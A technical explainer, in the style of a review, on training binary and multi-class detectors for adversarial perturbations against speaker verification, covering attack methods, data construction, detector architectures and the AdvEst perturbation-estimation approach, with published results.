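# Detecting adversarial perturbations against speaker verification with binary classifiers, scored by AUC and equal error rate

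## Speaker verification and the perturbations that fool it

Automatic speaker verification uses a person's voice to check their claimed identity. A caller tells a bank who they are, and software decides whether the voice matches a recording that the real customer supplied earlier. Phones, voice assistants and in-car systems use the same technique. A very small, computed change to the caller's recording can reverse the decision, making the software accept an impostor or reject the real customer. One defence is to train a second model to detect recordings with such changes.

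### From two recordings to a decision

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides speaker verification into training, enrolment and recognition. In training, a neural network learns to tell speakers apart from a large collection of speech. At enrolment, the customer supplies one or more recordings, and the network turns them into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises the voice. At recognition, the network computes a second embedding from the test recording, and a scoring function compares the two.

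The x-vector system, which recurs throughout the detection literature, shows the steps in more detail. The version that Li, Zhong and colleagues built for *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) takes a 25-millisecond window of sound every 10 milliseconds and describes each window by 24 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarize the shape of the spectrum. The first layers of the network process these windows in sequence. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole utterance, and later layers compress the result into the embedding, the x-vector.

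Some systems score the two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. Others, including this one, use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model of how embeddings vary within and between speakers. Its score is a log likelihood ratio:

S = log [ P(ω₁, ω₂ | same speaker) / P(ω₁, ω₂ | different speakers) ]

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the enrolled and test embeddings. The system accepts the claim if S reaches a threshold τ.

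Researchers test a verifier on pairs of recordings. It can falsely reject a pair from one speaker (a target trial) or falsely accept a pair from two speakers (a non-target trial). The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent. Current verifiers have very low EERs on ordinary speech. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, measured between 0.20% and 1.25% for four of them. Papers on detection also report an EER for the detector, where a high value means that the defence works poorly, whereas a high verification EER under attack means that the attack is effective.

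Speaker identification, unlike verification, decides which speaker on a fixed list produced a recording. A closed-set identification system always names someone on the list, even when the speaker is a stranger. Many experiments on attacks still use identification models because the two tasks share most of their components. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that chose among 251 speakers, reasoning that most verification networks learn their embeddings through this kind of classification.

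A classifier trained on attacks against speaker identification seems to lose some accuracy, though not a great deal, on attacks against speaker verification. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on attacks against an identification model to name the attack method used on a recording. It was right 90.2% of the time on further attacks of that kind and 84.6% of the time on attacks against verification.

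### What the attacker adds

An adversarial utterance is a genuine recording x plus a perturbation δ:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The bound ε limits the size of the perturbation, and p denotes how that size is measured. The attacker looks for the δ within this bound that moves the verifier's score furthest in the wrong direction. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, write this as maximising k · S(enrolled, test + δ), where k is −1 for a target trial and +1 for a non-target trial, so the attacker lowers the true speaker's score and raises the impostor's. Most methods find the direction of δ from the gradient, which gives how fast the score changes as each number in the recording rises. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the recording, rather than the network's parameters as in training.

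An adversarially perturbed recording still sounds like the person who spoke, unlike one made by voice cloning. Li and colleagues (2019) played eight listeners 50 pairs of original and adversarial recordings and asked which of the two matched a third. The listeners were right 51.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

There are four usual ways to measure δ:

- The L0 norm counts how many numbers the attacker changed.
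- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change.

Four seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contains 64,000 samples. If an attacker shifts every sample by 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.001, an L0 norm of 64,000, an L1 norm of 64 and an L2 norm of about 0.25. A click that changes a single sample by 0.25 has about the same L2 norm, but its L0 norm is 1 and its L-infinity norm is 250 times as large. The choice of norm therefore determines whether the attacker makes small changes throughout the recording or large changes to a few samples, and a detector trained to find one kind of perturbation may miss the other.

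Values of ε from different papers are rarely comparable because attacks perturb different things. Jati and colleagues changed the waveform, which they regard as the more realistic attack. Li and colleagues (2020) changed the MFCCs, which assumes the attacker can alter values inside the system. An ε of 1 is modest for MFCCs but would be enormous for a waveform that runs from −1 to 1.

### Attack methods and their traces

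The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It moves every number in the input up or down by exactly ε, according to the sign of the gradient.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each and clips the total change at ε. Li and colleagues (2020) used five steps of ε/5. An input value therefore changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all five steps, so the perturbation is less uniform than FGSM's.

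Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes the basic iterative method (BIM). As Villalba and colleagues define it, the attacker starts from several random perturbations, keeps the most damaging result, and may bound the L1 or L2 norm instead of L-infinity. Bai and colleagues, however, start PGD from the unaltered recording, which makes it identical to BIM under an L-infinity bound. A detector that is trained on BIM and also detects "PGD" may therefore not have been tested on a new attack.

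The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes one input feature at a time, always the one with the most influence on the output. Papernot and colleagues introduced it for images in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), where it succeeded 97% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input features, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). Li and colleagues (2020) ran it for 300 steps on MFCCs. Four seconds of speech give about 9,600 of these coefficients, so the attack could change at most about 3% of them.

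The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that still produces the error, rather than doing the most damage within a fixed bound. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. On handwritten digits, the L0 version changed 16 pixels on average, while two variants of JSMA changed 45 and 56. In speech, Jati and colleagues found that the L-infinity version had a signal-to-noise ratio about 30 decibels higher than that of FGSM or PGD, which means roughly a thousandth of the perturbation power. It still cut identification accuracy from 94% to 2%.

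A network can detect these differences in the audio. On attacks against verification, Villalba and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 97.9% of the L0 Carlini-Wagner utterances and 90.4% of the FGSM ones. It mostly confused similar attacks, labelling 33.5% of L2-bounded PGD utterances as L1-bounded PGD and 13.3% of BIM utterances (Iter-FGSM in the paper) as L-infinity PGD.

### White-box and transferred attacks

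An attacker needs a model to compute a gradient. In a white-box attack, that model is the deployed verifier, and the attacker knows its architecture and parameters. Banks do not publish their verifiers, so a more plausible attacker computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it also works on the deployed one. In both cases, the model used for the computation is called the victim system here, though papers on transfer often call it the surrogate or substitute and use "victim" for the system the attacker wants to enter. A third kind of attacker needs no gradient and repeatedly queries the deployed system, using the scores it returns to refine the perturbation.

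Perturbations made against one verifier can fool another because different verifiers learn similar things, but the success rate varies widely. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, ran PGD against four verifiers trained on the same corpus and tried every perturbation on all four. Perturbations always fooled the verifier they were made against (the white-box case). Those made against a single other verifier succeeded between 11.2% and 78.2% of the time, depending on the pair. Those made to fool three verifiers at once succeeded against the fourth between 66.7% and 88.9% of the time. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker into a phone cut white-box success to 33.5% against RawNet, which learns its features directly from the waveform, but left it at 100% against ECAPA, which uses MFCCs.

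Perturbations computed on one system can also fool another with a quite different design. Li and colleagues (2019) computed them on an i-vector system, an older statistical design without a neural network, and tested them on an x-vector system. At ε = 5, the x-vector system's EER rose from 6.62% to 57.43%.

### How far a verifier can fall

Li and colleagues (2020) attacked an x-vector verifier on VoxCeleb1, a corpus of short clips of celebrities' speech, using 40 test speakers.

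| Attack method | ε | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.97% |
| BIM | 0.3 | 39.87% |
| BIM | 1.0 | 95.02% |
| BIM | 2.0 | 99.96% |
| JSMA | 1.0 | 20.41% |
| JSMA | 3.0 | 48.28% |
| JSMA | 5.0 | 60.22% |

An EER of 95% means that, at the threshold where the two error rates meet, the verifier rejects 95% of true speakers and accepts 95% of impostors. The attacker causes this by pushing same-speaker scores down and different-speaker scores up until most impostors outscore most true speakers. The scores still separate the two groups, but in the wrong order, so reversing every decision would make the verifier right 95% of the time. Villalba and colleagues call an EER of 50% "the worst possible", which is true of a system whose scores carry no information, such as one that tosses a coin.

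Plain noise spoils the match between two recordings of the same person, but it does not make a stranger resemble the enrolled speaker. Li and colleagues (2019) attacked an i-vector system with one-step FGSM and got an EER of 97.64% at ε = 1 but only 50.25% at ε = 5, while the false acceptance rate fell from 96.87% to 18.14%. They attribute the drop to the larger perturbation acting as noise and no longer working as an attack.

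These EERs are for an attacker who interferes with both kinds of trial. An impostor only needs false acceptances, so the success rates in the transfer experiments are closer to the practical risk. The weakness extends beyond older verifiers with error rates near 6%. Bai and colleagues tested four others in 2026, and white-box attacks of 200 steps pushed the EER to around 80% in most cases, with perturbations at most a thousandth as powerful as the speech.

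### A gate in front of the verifier

A detector gives the test recording a detector score before the verifier receives it. If the score exceeds the detector's own threshold, the system flags the recording and can refuse the attempt or refer it to a person. Otherwise the recording goes to the verifier unchanged. Detection is one of three families of defence described in *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023). The other two strengthen the verifier or clean the audio.

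Developers usually strengthen a verifier through adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial utterances during training and teach the verifier to answer correctly on them. In the experiments of Jati and colleagues, this raised identification accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 0% to 43% and lowered accuracy on genuine speech from 94% to 92%. Accuracy under the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack reached only 9%, probably because the training had used L-infinity perturbations. Developers must also repeat the training for every verifier.

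Purification alters every recording to try to destroy any perturbation in it. Bai and colleagues tested AudioPure, a purifier that adds noise and then removes it with a generative model. Under a 50-step attack, AudioPure lowered one verifier's EER from 69.35% to 3.85%, but it also raised the EER on unattacked recordings from 1.25% to 2.90%. Bai and colleagues' own purifier raised the latter only to 1.75%.

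A detector does not change the verifier or the genuine audio. Li and colleagues (2020) add that systems already use separate networks to catch replayed and synthetic speech, so a single detector might eventually handle every kind of fraud. However, a detector can mistake honest users' speech for an attack, and unlike purification, it needs a threshold. Bai and colleagues consider the need for a threshold a disadvantage because the right value may change with the verifier or the kind of recording.

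Wu and colleagues divide detectors by what knowledge of attacks they require. Some detectors look for a property that genuine speech has and adversarial speech lacks, such as a verification score that barely changes when software re-synthesises the recording. A binary classifier instead learns the difference from examples of both, so whoever builds the training set must choose the attack methods, strengths and victim systems used to produce the adversarial examples.

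## Training a binary classifier on genuine and adversarial speech

Detectors of this kind were first built for images. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, used a simple binary classifier to separate attacked images from clean ones with more than 99% accuracy. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, described the method that speech researchers still follow. They attacked every image in a training set, labelled the originals 0 and the attacked copies 1, and trained a small network to output the probability that an image is adversarial. *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019) applied the idea to attacks on systems that transcribe speech. Li and colleagues (2020) then made what they describe as the first attempt to protect a speaker verifier with a separate detection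 network.

### Making the labelled pairs

The process starts with a victim system, because its gradient determines the perturbation. Li and colleagues trained i-vector, x-vector and r-vector verifiers on 1,211 speakers from VoxCeleb1. The r-vector system computes its embedding with a 34-layer residual network and scores by cosine similarity. The researchers drew the recordings to attack from the remaining 40 speakers' 4,874 utterances.

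Li and colleagues varied the attack method and its strength, using BIM with ε at 0.3, 1 or 2, and JSMA with ε at 1, 3 or 5. They built a separate data set of genuine and adversarial speech for each combination of victim, method and strength.

An attack on a verifier also needs an enrolled voice that the altered recording should match or fail to match. VoxCeleb1 lists 37,720 trials, nearly eight for each utterance. Li and colleagues drew one at random for each utterance; attacking every trial would have produced far more adversarial speech than genuine speech. Exactly half of the listed trials, 18,860, pair different speakers (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023, *AdvSV*). So roughly half of the adversarial utterances are recordings of the true speaker, altered to get that speaker rejected, which would be of little use to most fraudsters. Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked only different-speaker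 trials.

Li and colleagues obtained about 4,500 pairs of genuine and adversarial utterances per attack setting. The utterances in each pair have the same speaker, words, microphone and background noise, so the detector can distinguish them only by the perturbation.

If genuine and adversarial recordings differ in more than the perturbation, a detector may learn some other difference. Wang and colleagues (2023) played attacked recordings through a loudspeaker into a phone and tested a detector trained only on genuine speech taken straight from the corpus. Its EER was 3.49%. However, the detector did almost as well on replayed recordings with no perturbation, with an EER of 6.66%. When the researchers replayed the genuine training speech too, the EER on the attacked recordings rose to 33.53%, because the detector had mostly been picking up the effects of the loudspeaker and the phone.

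The last step is to split the data into training and test sets. Li and colleagues used 30 speakers for training and 10 for testing, and kept the same 10 for every attack setting. A genuine utterance and its adversarial copy are therefore always in the same set, and the detector is tested on speakers that were not in its training data. Villalba and colleagues could not split by speaker, because an identification model can only identify speakers it was trained on. They put 90% of each speaker's utterances in the training set and 10% in the test set, so their identification tests use new recordings of speakers from the training set.

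### Fixed settings, random settings and failed attacks

Fixed attack settings can produce very regular perturbations. Li and colleagues' BIM takes five equal steps, so at ε = 0.3 every coefficient ends up 0.06, 0.18 or 0.3 away from its original value, unless a gradient is exactly zero. A detector trained on this data alone can rely on those amounts, and nothing in the training discourages it from doing so.

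Villalba and colleagues drew the settings at random for each attack. They perturbed the waveform, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Setting | Attack methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bound ε | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.000003 to 0.03 |
| Step size | BIM, PGD | 0.000001 to 0.005 |
| Number of steps | PGD | 10 to 100 |
| Random starts | PGD | 2 to 5 |
| Number of steps | Carlini-Wagner | 10 to 200 (L0 version: 10 to 100) |
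| Confidence | Carlini-Wagner | 0 to 3 |

The confidence parameter sets how far the Carlini-Wagner attack continues past the point where the verifier makes an error. Values of ε and step size are drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold range is equally likely. As a result, about a quarter of the ε values lie below 0.00003, roughly one step of 16-bit audio. Because the ranges are so wide, the detector can't rely on a single perturbation amplitude to identify adversarial utterances and has to learn patterns that hold across many attack strengths.

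Villalba and colleagues ran each of eight attack versions on 25% of the utterances and kept only the attacks that changed the victim system's decision from right to wrong. This filter removes many of the faintest perturbations, since those rarely work. The test data held 3,475 successful attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio near 40 decibels, 1,738 near 50 and only 316 near 60. The faintest perturbations are also the hardest to detect. A network that Villalba and colleagues trained to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio mistook 1.5% of the 40-decibel attacks for genuine speech, 3.7% of the 50-decibel ones and 20.3% of the 60-decibel ones, so discarding failed attacks probably makes the test easier.

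The filter also changes the mix of methods. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, reused the procedure and sampled the same share of utterances for every method to get a balanced set. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, used it again, which left 31,000 to 34,000 training utterances from each Carlini-Wagner version, 24,000 from FGSM, and between 16,000 and 18,000 from BIM and each version of PGD. Carlini-Wagner makes up just over half of the adversarial training data, presumably because it searches for a perturbation that works, while the other methods use a random ε that is often too small.

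Joshi and colleagues (2024) also filtered the genuine speech, keeping only utterances corresponding to successful attacks. If an attack counted as successful only when the verification system had been correct before the perturbation, as it did for Villalba and colleagues, then the genuine class excludes recordings that the system gets wrong without an attack. Those recordings are probably noisier, so a detector tested without them may raise fewer false alarms than it would on ordinary calls.

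Li and colleagues do not describe filtering out failed attacks. Their weakest JSMA setting raised the x-vector verifier's EER only to 20.41%, so the verifier still made the right decision on about four in five perturbed recordings at the equal-error threshold, but all were labeled adversarial. A detector's miss rate on this data therefore includes many recordings that would not have fooled the verifier, whereas Villalba and colleagues exclude such recordings. For a bank, the miss rate on filtered data is closer to the loss it faces, though flagging a failed attack would still reveal an attempt.

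Wang and colleagues (2025) run PGD in steps of 0.0005 and stop as soon as the victim model accepts the impostor, or after 20 steps. Most methods with a fixed number of steps continue after the attack has succeeded and leave a larger perturbation than the attacker needed. Stopping early gives the detector examples with fainter perturbations, like those a careful attacker would produce. It also ties the data more closely to one victim model and its threshold, which together determine when the attack stops.

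### The network, layer by layer

Li and colleagues' detector is a small convolutional network in the style of VGG, an image-recognition design that stacks layers of small filters.

The detector receives the same 24 MFCCs per 10 milliseconds as the verifiers, so four seconds of speech becomes a grid of 24 by about 400 numbers. Li and colleagues chose these features with the most powerful attacker in mind, one who can alter the verifier's input. The detector also receives any changes that attacker makes to the MFCCs.

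A detector that takes MFCCs as input may lose the clearest evidence of an attack when the attacker perturbs the waveform. MFCCs have coarse resolution at high frequencies by design, and *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that attacks on speech recognition noticeably alter the energy there. The detector always has some evidence, though, because an attack on an MFCC-based verifier has to change the MFCCs somehow.

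The classifier begins with four convolutional layers, each of which slides 64 filters of 2 by 2 cells over the grid and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). Li and colleagues put convolutions first because the differences between genuine and adversarial speech are subtle and local. If the filters move one cell at a time, each output of the fourth layer depends on a patch of 5 by 5 cells, or five neighbouring coefficients over 65 milliseconds. That is too short to contain a word but long enough to capture an odd jump between neighbouring cells. The four layers have about 50,000 parameters, a sensible size for a training set of 30 speakers.

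As in the x-vector network, the next layer pools over time by taking the mean and standard deviation over the whole utterance, which gives a vector of fixed size. Pooling also suits the attacks because it combines the many weak traces they leave throughout the recording. The standard deviation should help with JSMA in particular, because a few large changes in an otherwise untouched recording raise the standard deviation more than the mean.

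**Dense layers and output.** Two layers of 512 units combine the pooled statistics. During training, dropout switches off a random 20% of these units at each step, which stops the network from depending on a handful of them. A final layer produces two numbers, g for genuine and a for adversarial, and the softmax function converts them into a probability that the utterance is adversarial:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵍ)

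The usual loss for such an output is cross-entropy, which Metzen and colleagues minimised for their image detector. With a label y of 1 for adversarial and 0 for genuine, the average over N utterances is:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

An adversarial utterance with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate training. Li and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, a common variant of gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Their detector score is log p.

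Cross-entropy also explains why they wanted equal numbers of the two classes. Joshi and colleagues (2024) trained on 190,000 adversarial utterances and 108,000 genuine ones. A well-calibrated detector trained on that mixture gives a recording that fits both classes equally well a 0.64 probability of being adversarial, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag it. In principle, the imbalance shifts all scores in the same direction without changing their order, so a different threshold can correct it.

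### Why matched tests give more than 99%

Li and colleagues first tested each detector on the same victim, method and strength that they had used to train it.

| Victim system | Attack method | ε | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | BIM | 0.3 | 99.83% |
| x-vector | BIM | 1.0 | 100.00% |
| x-vector | BIM | 2.0 | 100.00% |
| x-vector | JSMA | 1.0 | 99.44% |
| x-vector | JSMA | 3.0 | 100.00% |
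| x-vector | JSMA | 5.0 | 100.00% |
| i-vector | BIM | 0.3 | 99.87% |
| r-vector | BIM | 0.3 | 99.70% |

If the ten test speakers supplied a quarter of the roughly 9,000 utterances, an accuracy of 99.83% means about four mistakes. A detector trained on BIM and JSMA together did nearly as well, with 99.48% on BIM and 99.09% on JSMA.

These results show that a small network can detect the perturbations in voices it was not trained on. But the test is easy because every adversarial utterance comes from the same algorithm, with the same settings, as the training examples, so a detector can pass by learning one narrow pattern. The same detectors fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on some attacks that were not in their training data.

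Li and colleagues probably also made detection easier by adding the perturbation directly to the MFCCs, which are the detector's input, so it reaches the detector unchanged. In their earlier work on i-vector systems, Li and colleagues (2019) converted perturbed features back into audio only when the second system needed different features. Direct changes can break the structure of genuine MFCCs, in which neighbouring columns tend to be similar because each 25-millisecond window shares 15 milliseconds with the next. JSMA selects single cells without accounting for this similarity, so the altered grid may not correspond to any real sound, in which case a fraudster who can only submit audio could not produce it.

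Neither Li and colleagues (2020) nor Villalba and colleagues tested their speech detectors against an attacker who also tries to fool the detector. For images, Metzen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the detector's parameters and follows a weighted mix of two gradients, one to fool the classifier and one to lower the detector's output. They countered by computing new perturbations against the current detector throughout training, instead of using a fixed data set. Gong and colleagues found it difficult to disguise adversarial images from their classifier in a second round of attack, so the evidence is mixed even for images.

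### Learning to name the attack

Villalba and colleagues trained their network to decide whether a recording was genuine and, if not, which of the eight attack versions had produced it. This task is harder than binary classification. They used the x-vector approach from speaker verification but replaced the speaker labels with attack labels.

Thin-ResNet34 is a residual network that has 34 layers with relatively few filters each (16 to 128). Each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep networks easier to train. As in Li and colleagues' detector, a pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation over time. The next layer compresses the result into an embedding of 10 numbers, which Villalba and colleagues call an attack signature. They chose 10 by experiment. Their speaker embeddings have 256 numbers, but those have to distinguish thousands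 of people, and the signature only nine classes.

The loss is an additive angular margin softmax. It gives each class a direction in the embedding space and measures the angle θ between the embedding and each direction. For an utterance of class y, the loss is:

L = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j) ) ]

The sum runs over the other classes j, s is a scaling constant and m is the margin, here 0.2 radians or about 11.5 degrees. If an embedding lies 40 degrees from its own class and 45 degrees from the nearest other class, an ordinary classifier would already classify it correctly. The margin raises the 40 degrees to 51.5 in the loss, so training continues to pull the embedding towards its own class. The classes end up in tight clusters with gaps between them.

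An embedding has more uses than a single probability. Investigators can compare two embeddings to judge whether the same kind of attack produced both recordings, or fit a simple classifier to a few embeddings from a new source. They can also use the network as a binary detector by adding up the probabilities of the eight attack classes. Joshi and colleagues (2024) instead retrained a network of this family with two classes, after using a denoiser to estimate the perturbation.

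### From identification to verification

The signature network learned only from attacks on speaker identification, and its lower accuracy on attacks against verification includes every case in which it confused one attack with another. Such confusions do not matter to a system that only needs to know whether to refuse a recording. The confusion matrices that Villalba and colleagues published allow the detection errors to be separated out:

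| | Attacks on identification | Attacks on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Right class among all nine | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| Genuine speech recognised as genuine | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Genuine speech labelled as an attack | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Attacks labelled genuine, average over the eight versions | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Attacks labelled genuine, worst version (L2 Carlini-Wagner) | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The network still catches nearly all the attacks, but its false alarms become about five times as frequent. It labels 4.1% of the genuine verification recordings as L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attacks, up from 0.3%, which accounts for most of the increase. Jati and colleagues had found that attack far fainter than FGSM or PGD. A plausible explanation is that the boundary between genuine speech and the faintest attacks depends on how ordinary recordings sound, and that this changed between the two tests.

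The identification and verification tests differ in their speakers as well as their task. The identification tests use VoxCeleb2 speakers whose other recordings were in the training data, while the verification tests use different speakers, from VoxCeleb1. The new voices could account for some or all of the extra false alarms, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the task. The victim model was similar in both cases, with a Thin-ResNet34 computing the speaker embeddings. When Villalba and colleagues tested the network on attacks against a speech recognition system, with a different architecture, corpus and attack toolkit, it correctly identified which attack was used only 5% of the time and classified about half of the attacked files as genuine speech.

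Later work relies on this transfer. Joshi and colleagues (2022) cite it as their reason for studying identification alone, and the 2024 detector also trains and tests on attacks against identification models. A bank that used such a detector to screen recordings before speaker verification should expect more false alarms than the identification tests show, at least until it resets the threshold using recordings of its own customers.

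## Estimating the perturbation before classifying it

Villalba and colleagues gave their network the attacked recording, which is almost entirely speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the speech's power. The speaker, the words and the microphone differ far more between recordings than the perturbation does but carry no information about the attack, so the network has to learn to ignore them. Joshi and colleagues (2022) proposed removing the speech first. Their method, AdvEst (adversarial perturbation estimation), passes only an estimate of the perturbation to the classifier.

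During training, researchers know the perturbation exactly, because they made the attacks themselves and still have the originals:

δ = x′ − x

A bank that receives a recording has only x′. AdvEst therefore uses a denoiser G, a network trained to turn x′ back into the genuine recording, and subtracts the result:

δ̂ = x′ − G(x′)

Replacing the first x′ with x + δ gives

δ̂ = δ + [x − G(x′)]

so the estimate is the true perturbation plus whatever error the denoiser makes in reproducing the speech. At 40 decibels the perturbation's amplitude is about 1% of the speech's. A denoiser that is off by 1% would sound excellent, but its error would be as large as the perturbation.

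### The denoiser

Joshi and colleagues needed a denoiser that works directly on the waveform, so they chose Conv-TasNet, a network designed to separate overlapping voices. Its encoder applies 128 filters to one-millisecond snippets, moving forward half a millisecond at a time. Six convolutional layers, each covering a longer stretch of time than the one before, then compute a mask, a set of numbers that scale the encoder's outputs. A decoder turns the scaled outputs back into a waveform.

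The denoiser learns in competition with a second network, the discriminator D, which tries to tell genuine recordings from denoised ones. This arrangement is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), where "adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks and has nothing to do with attacks on the verifier. The training objective has two parts:

L = L_GAN + 0.001 · L_spectral

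For each genuine recording x, L_GAN contains the term

−log [ 1 + Σ exp( D(G(x′)) − D(x) ) ]

where the sum runs over a set of denoised recordings. The term is close to zero if D scores x well above all of them, and strongly negative if any of them scores well above x. The discriminator tries to raise it and the denoiser to lower it. A matching term compares each denoised recording with a set of genuine ones.

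The adversarial loss alone would reward any output that resembles genuine speech, even if it no longer matched the original recording. The spectral loss prevents this by comparing spectrograms of the output and the clean original, computed with several window lengths.

Joshi and colleagues also tried conventional regression networks and simpler losses, and chose the GAN because it was best at identifying known attacks. Their main results are for the same task, so those results are slightly inflated if they chose the GAN using the test recordings.

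### Why ordinary speech enhancement did not serve

Existing networks for cleaning up speech learn to remove environmental noise, which Joshi and colleagues considered too different from adversarial perturbations. A later experiment supports them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, trained one denoiser on speech with faint recorded noise and another of the same design on attacked speech. They tested both on a version of BIM with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. These are their results for male speakers, whose verification EER without an attack was 1.21%:

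| Processing of the attacked recording | Signal-to-noise ratio against the original | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.23 dB | 56.74% |
| Denoiser trained on recorded noise | 31.29 dB | 56.63% |
| Denoiser trained on attacked speech | 35.10 dB | 30.67% |
| Added random noise | 23.92 dB | 13.03% |

The denoiser trained on recorded noise left the attack practically intact. Its output was so close to its input that the difference between them would probably give a classifier very little useful information.

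Adding random noise protected the verifier best of the three treatments, but it also moved the recording further from the original. Subtraction would then return mostly the added noise, so a method that disables a perturbation well can still be useless for isolating it.

Even the denoiser trained on attacked speech gave an improvement of only 3.9 decibels, which leaves about 40% of the error power in place. Chen and colleagues did much better, going from 32.43 to 42.64 decibels, but a trained network produced their perturbations in a single pass, which they suggest makes them easier for another network to learn. The attacks in AdvEst are all of the harder kind, computed separately for each recording from the victim model's gradients. AdvEst uses a different denoiser, but its estimates are probably rough too.

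### Four ways to train and test

To test whether rough estimates are good enough, Joshi and colleagues (2022) trained the Thin-ResNet34 signature network on different inputs and measured how often it classified the attack correctly. They used the same eight attack versions as Villalba and colleagues, and the denoiser had been trained on all eight.

| Input in training | Input in testing | Accuracy |
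|---|---|---|
| Attacked recording | Attacked recording | 92.23% |
| True perturbation | True perturbation | 96.26% |
| Estimated perturbation | Estimated perturbation | 90.79% |
| True perturbation | Estimated perturbation | 96.30% |

When the speech was removed perfectly, errors fell by about half, from 7.77% to 3.74%. This is the evidence for the claim that speech interferes with the classifier, although no deployed system could use the true perturbation. Joshi and colleagues write in the preprint that removing the speech "eliminates nuisance information", but in the published abstract they write that it "potentially" does.

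The network did slightly worse when trained and tested on estimated perturbations than on the raw audio. But when it was trained on true perturbations and tested on estimates, it matched the ideal case. Its 0.04-point lead over that case is about four of the 10,500 attacked test recordings, too small a difference to matter.

The mixed arrangement improved accuracy over raw audio on seven of the eight attack versions, all except L1-bounded PGD. The network still confused L1-bounded PGD with L2-bounded PGD, though it mislabelled far fewer L2 attacks as L1.

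### Why the mixed arrangement might work

Classifiers usually do best when their training data resembles the data they're used on, so it's odd that the mismatched arrangement worked better. The last two networks in the table received the same estimates at test time, and one of them got 96.30% right. The estimates must therefore contain enough information to identify nearly all the attacks, so the other network's lower accuracy has to come from what it learned in training.

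Joshi and colleagues offer no tested explanation. They observe that the estimates are worse than the true perturbations and propose training on the true ones to compensate. The mixed arrangement cut the EER on unknown attacks from 21.36% to 9.06%, and they speculate that the denoiser may handle unfamiliar perturbations differently, making them stand out. That can't explain the accuracy on known attacks, since the denoiser had trained on all of them.

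One possible explanation is that the denoiser and the classifier were trained on the same recordings. Because the denoiser was trained on the clean version of each one, its errors on those recordings may differ from its errors on new speech. A classifier trained on its estimates could therefore learn cues that are absent in testing. True perturbations contain no denoiser errors, so they would not provide such cues. Training the denoiser on one half of the data and the classifier on the other would test this.

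But training on estimates worked as well as training on true perturbations when Joshi and colleagues had their networks judge whether two recordings contained the same known attack. Both gave an EER of 5.14%, compared with 8.88% for raw audio. The known attacks in that test did not include Carlini-Wagner, which makes the faintest perturbations. Perhaps the denoiser's estimates of those perturbations hurt training for the naming task.

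Research on images also suggests that training on estimated perturbations can work. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, 2021) and Nicholson and Emanuele (*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, 2023) identified the attack method. Yao, Liu and colleagues (*Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, 2023) instead inferred properties of the victim model, such as its activation function. In every column of the table below, the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of input.

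| Study and data | Raw input | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues (2022), speech | 92.23% | 90.79% | 96.26% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 images | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet images | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele, ImageNet subset | 54.84% | 85.05% | 99.4% |
| Yao and colleagues, FGSM on CIFAR-10 | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
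| Yao and colleagues, Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |

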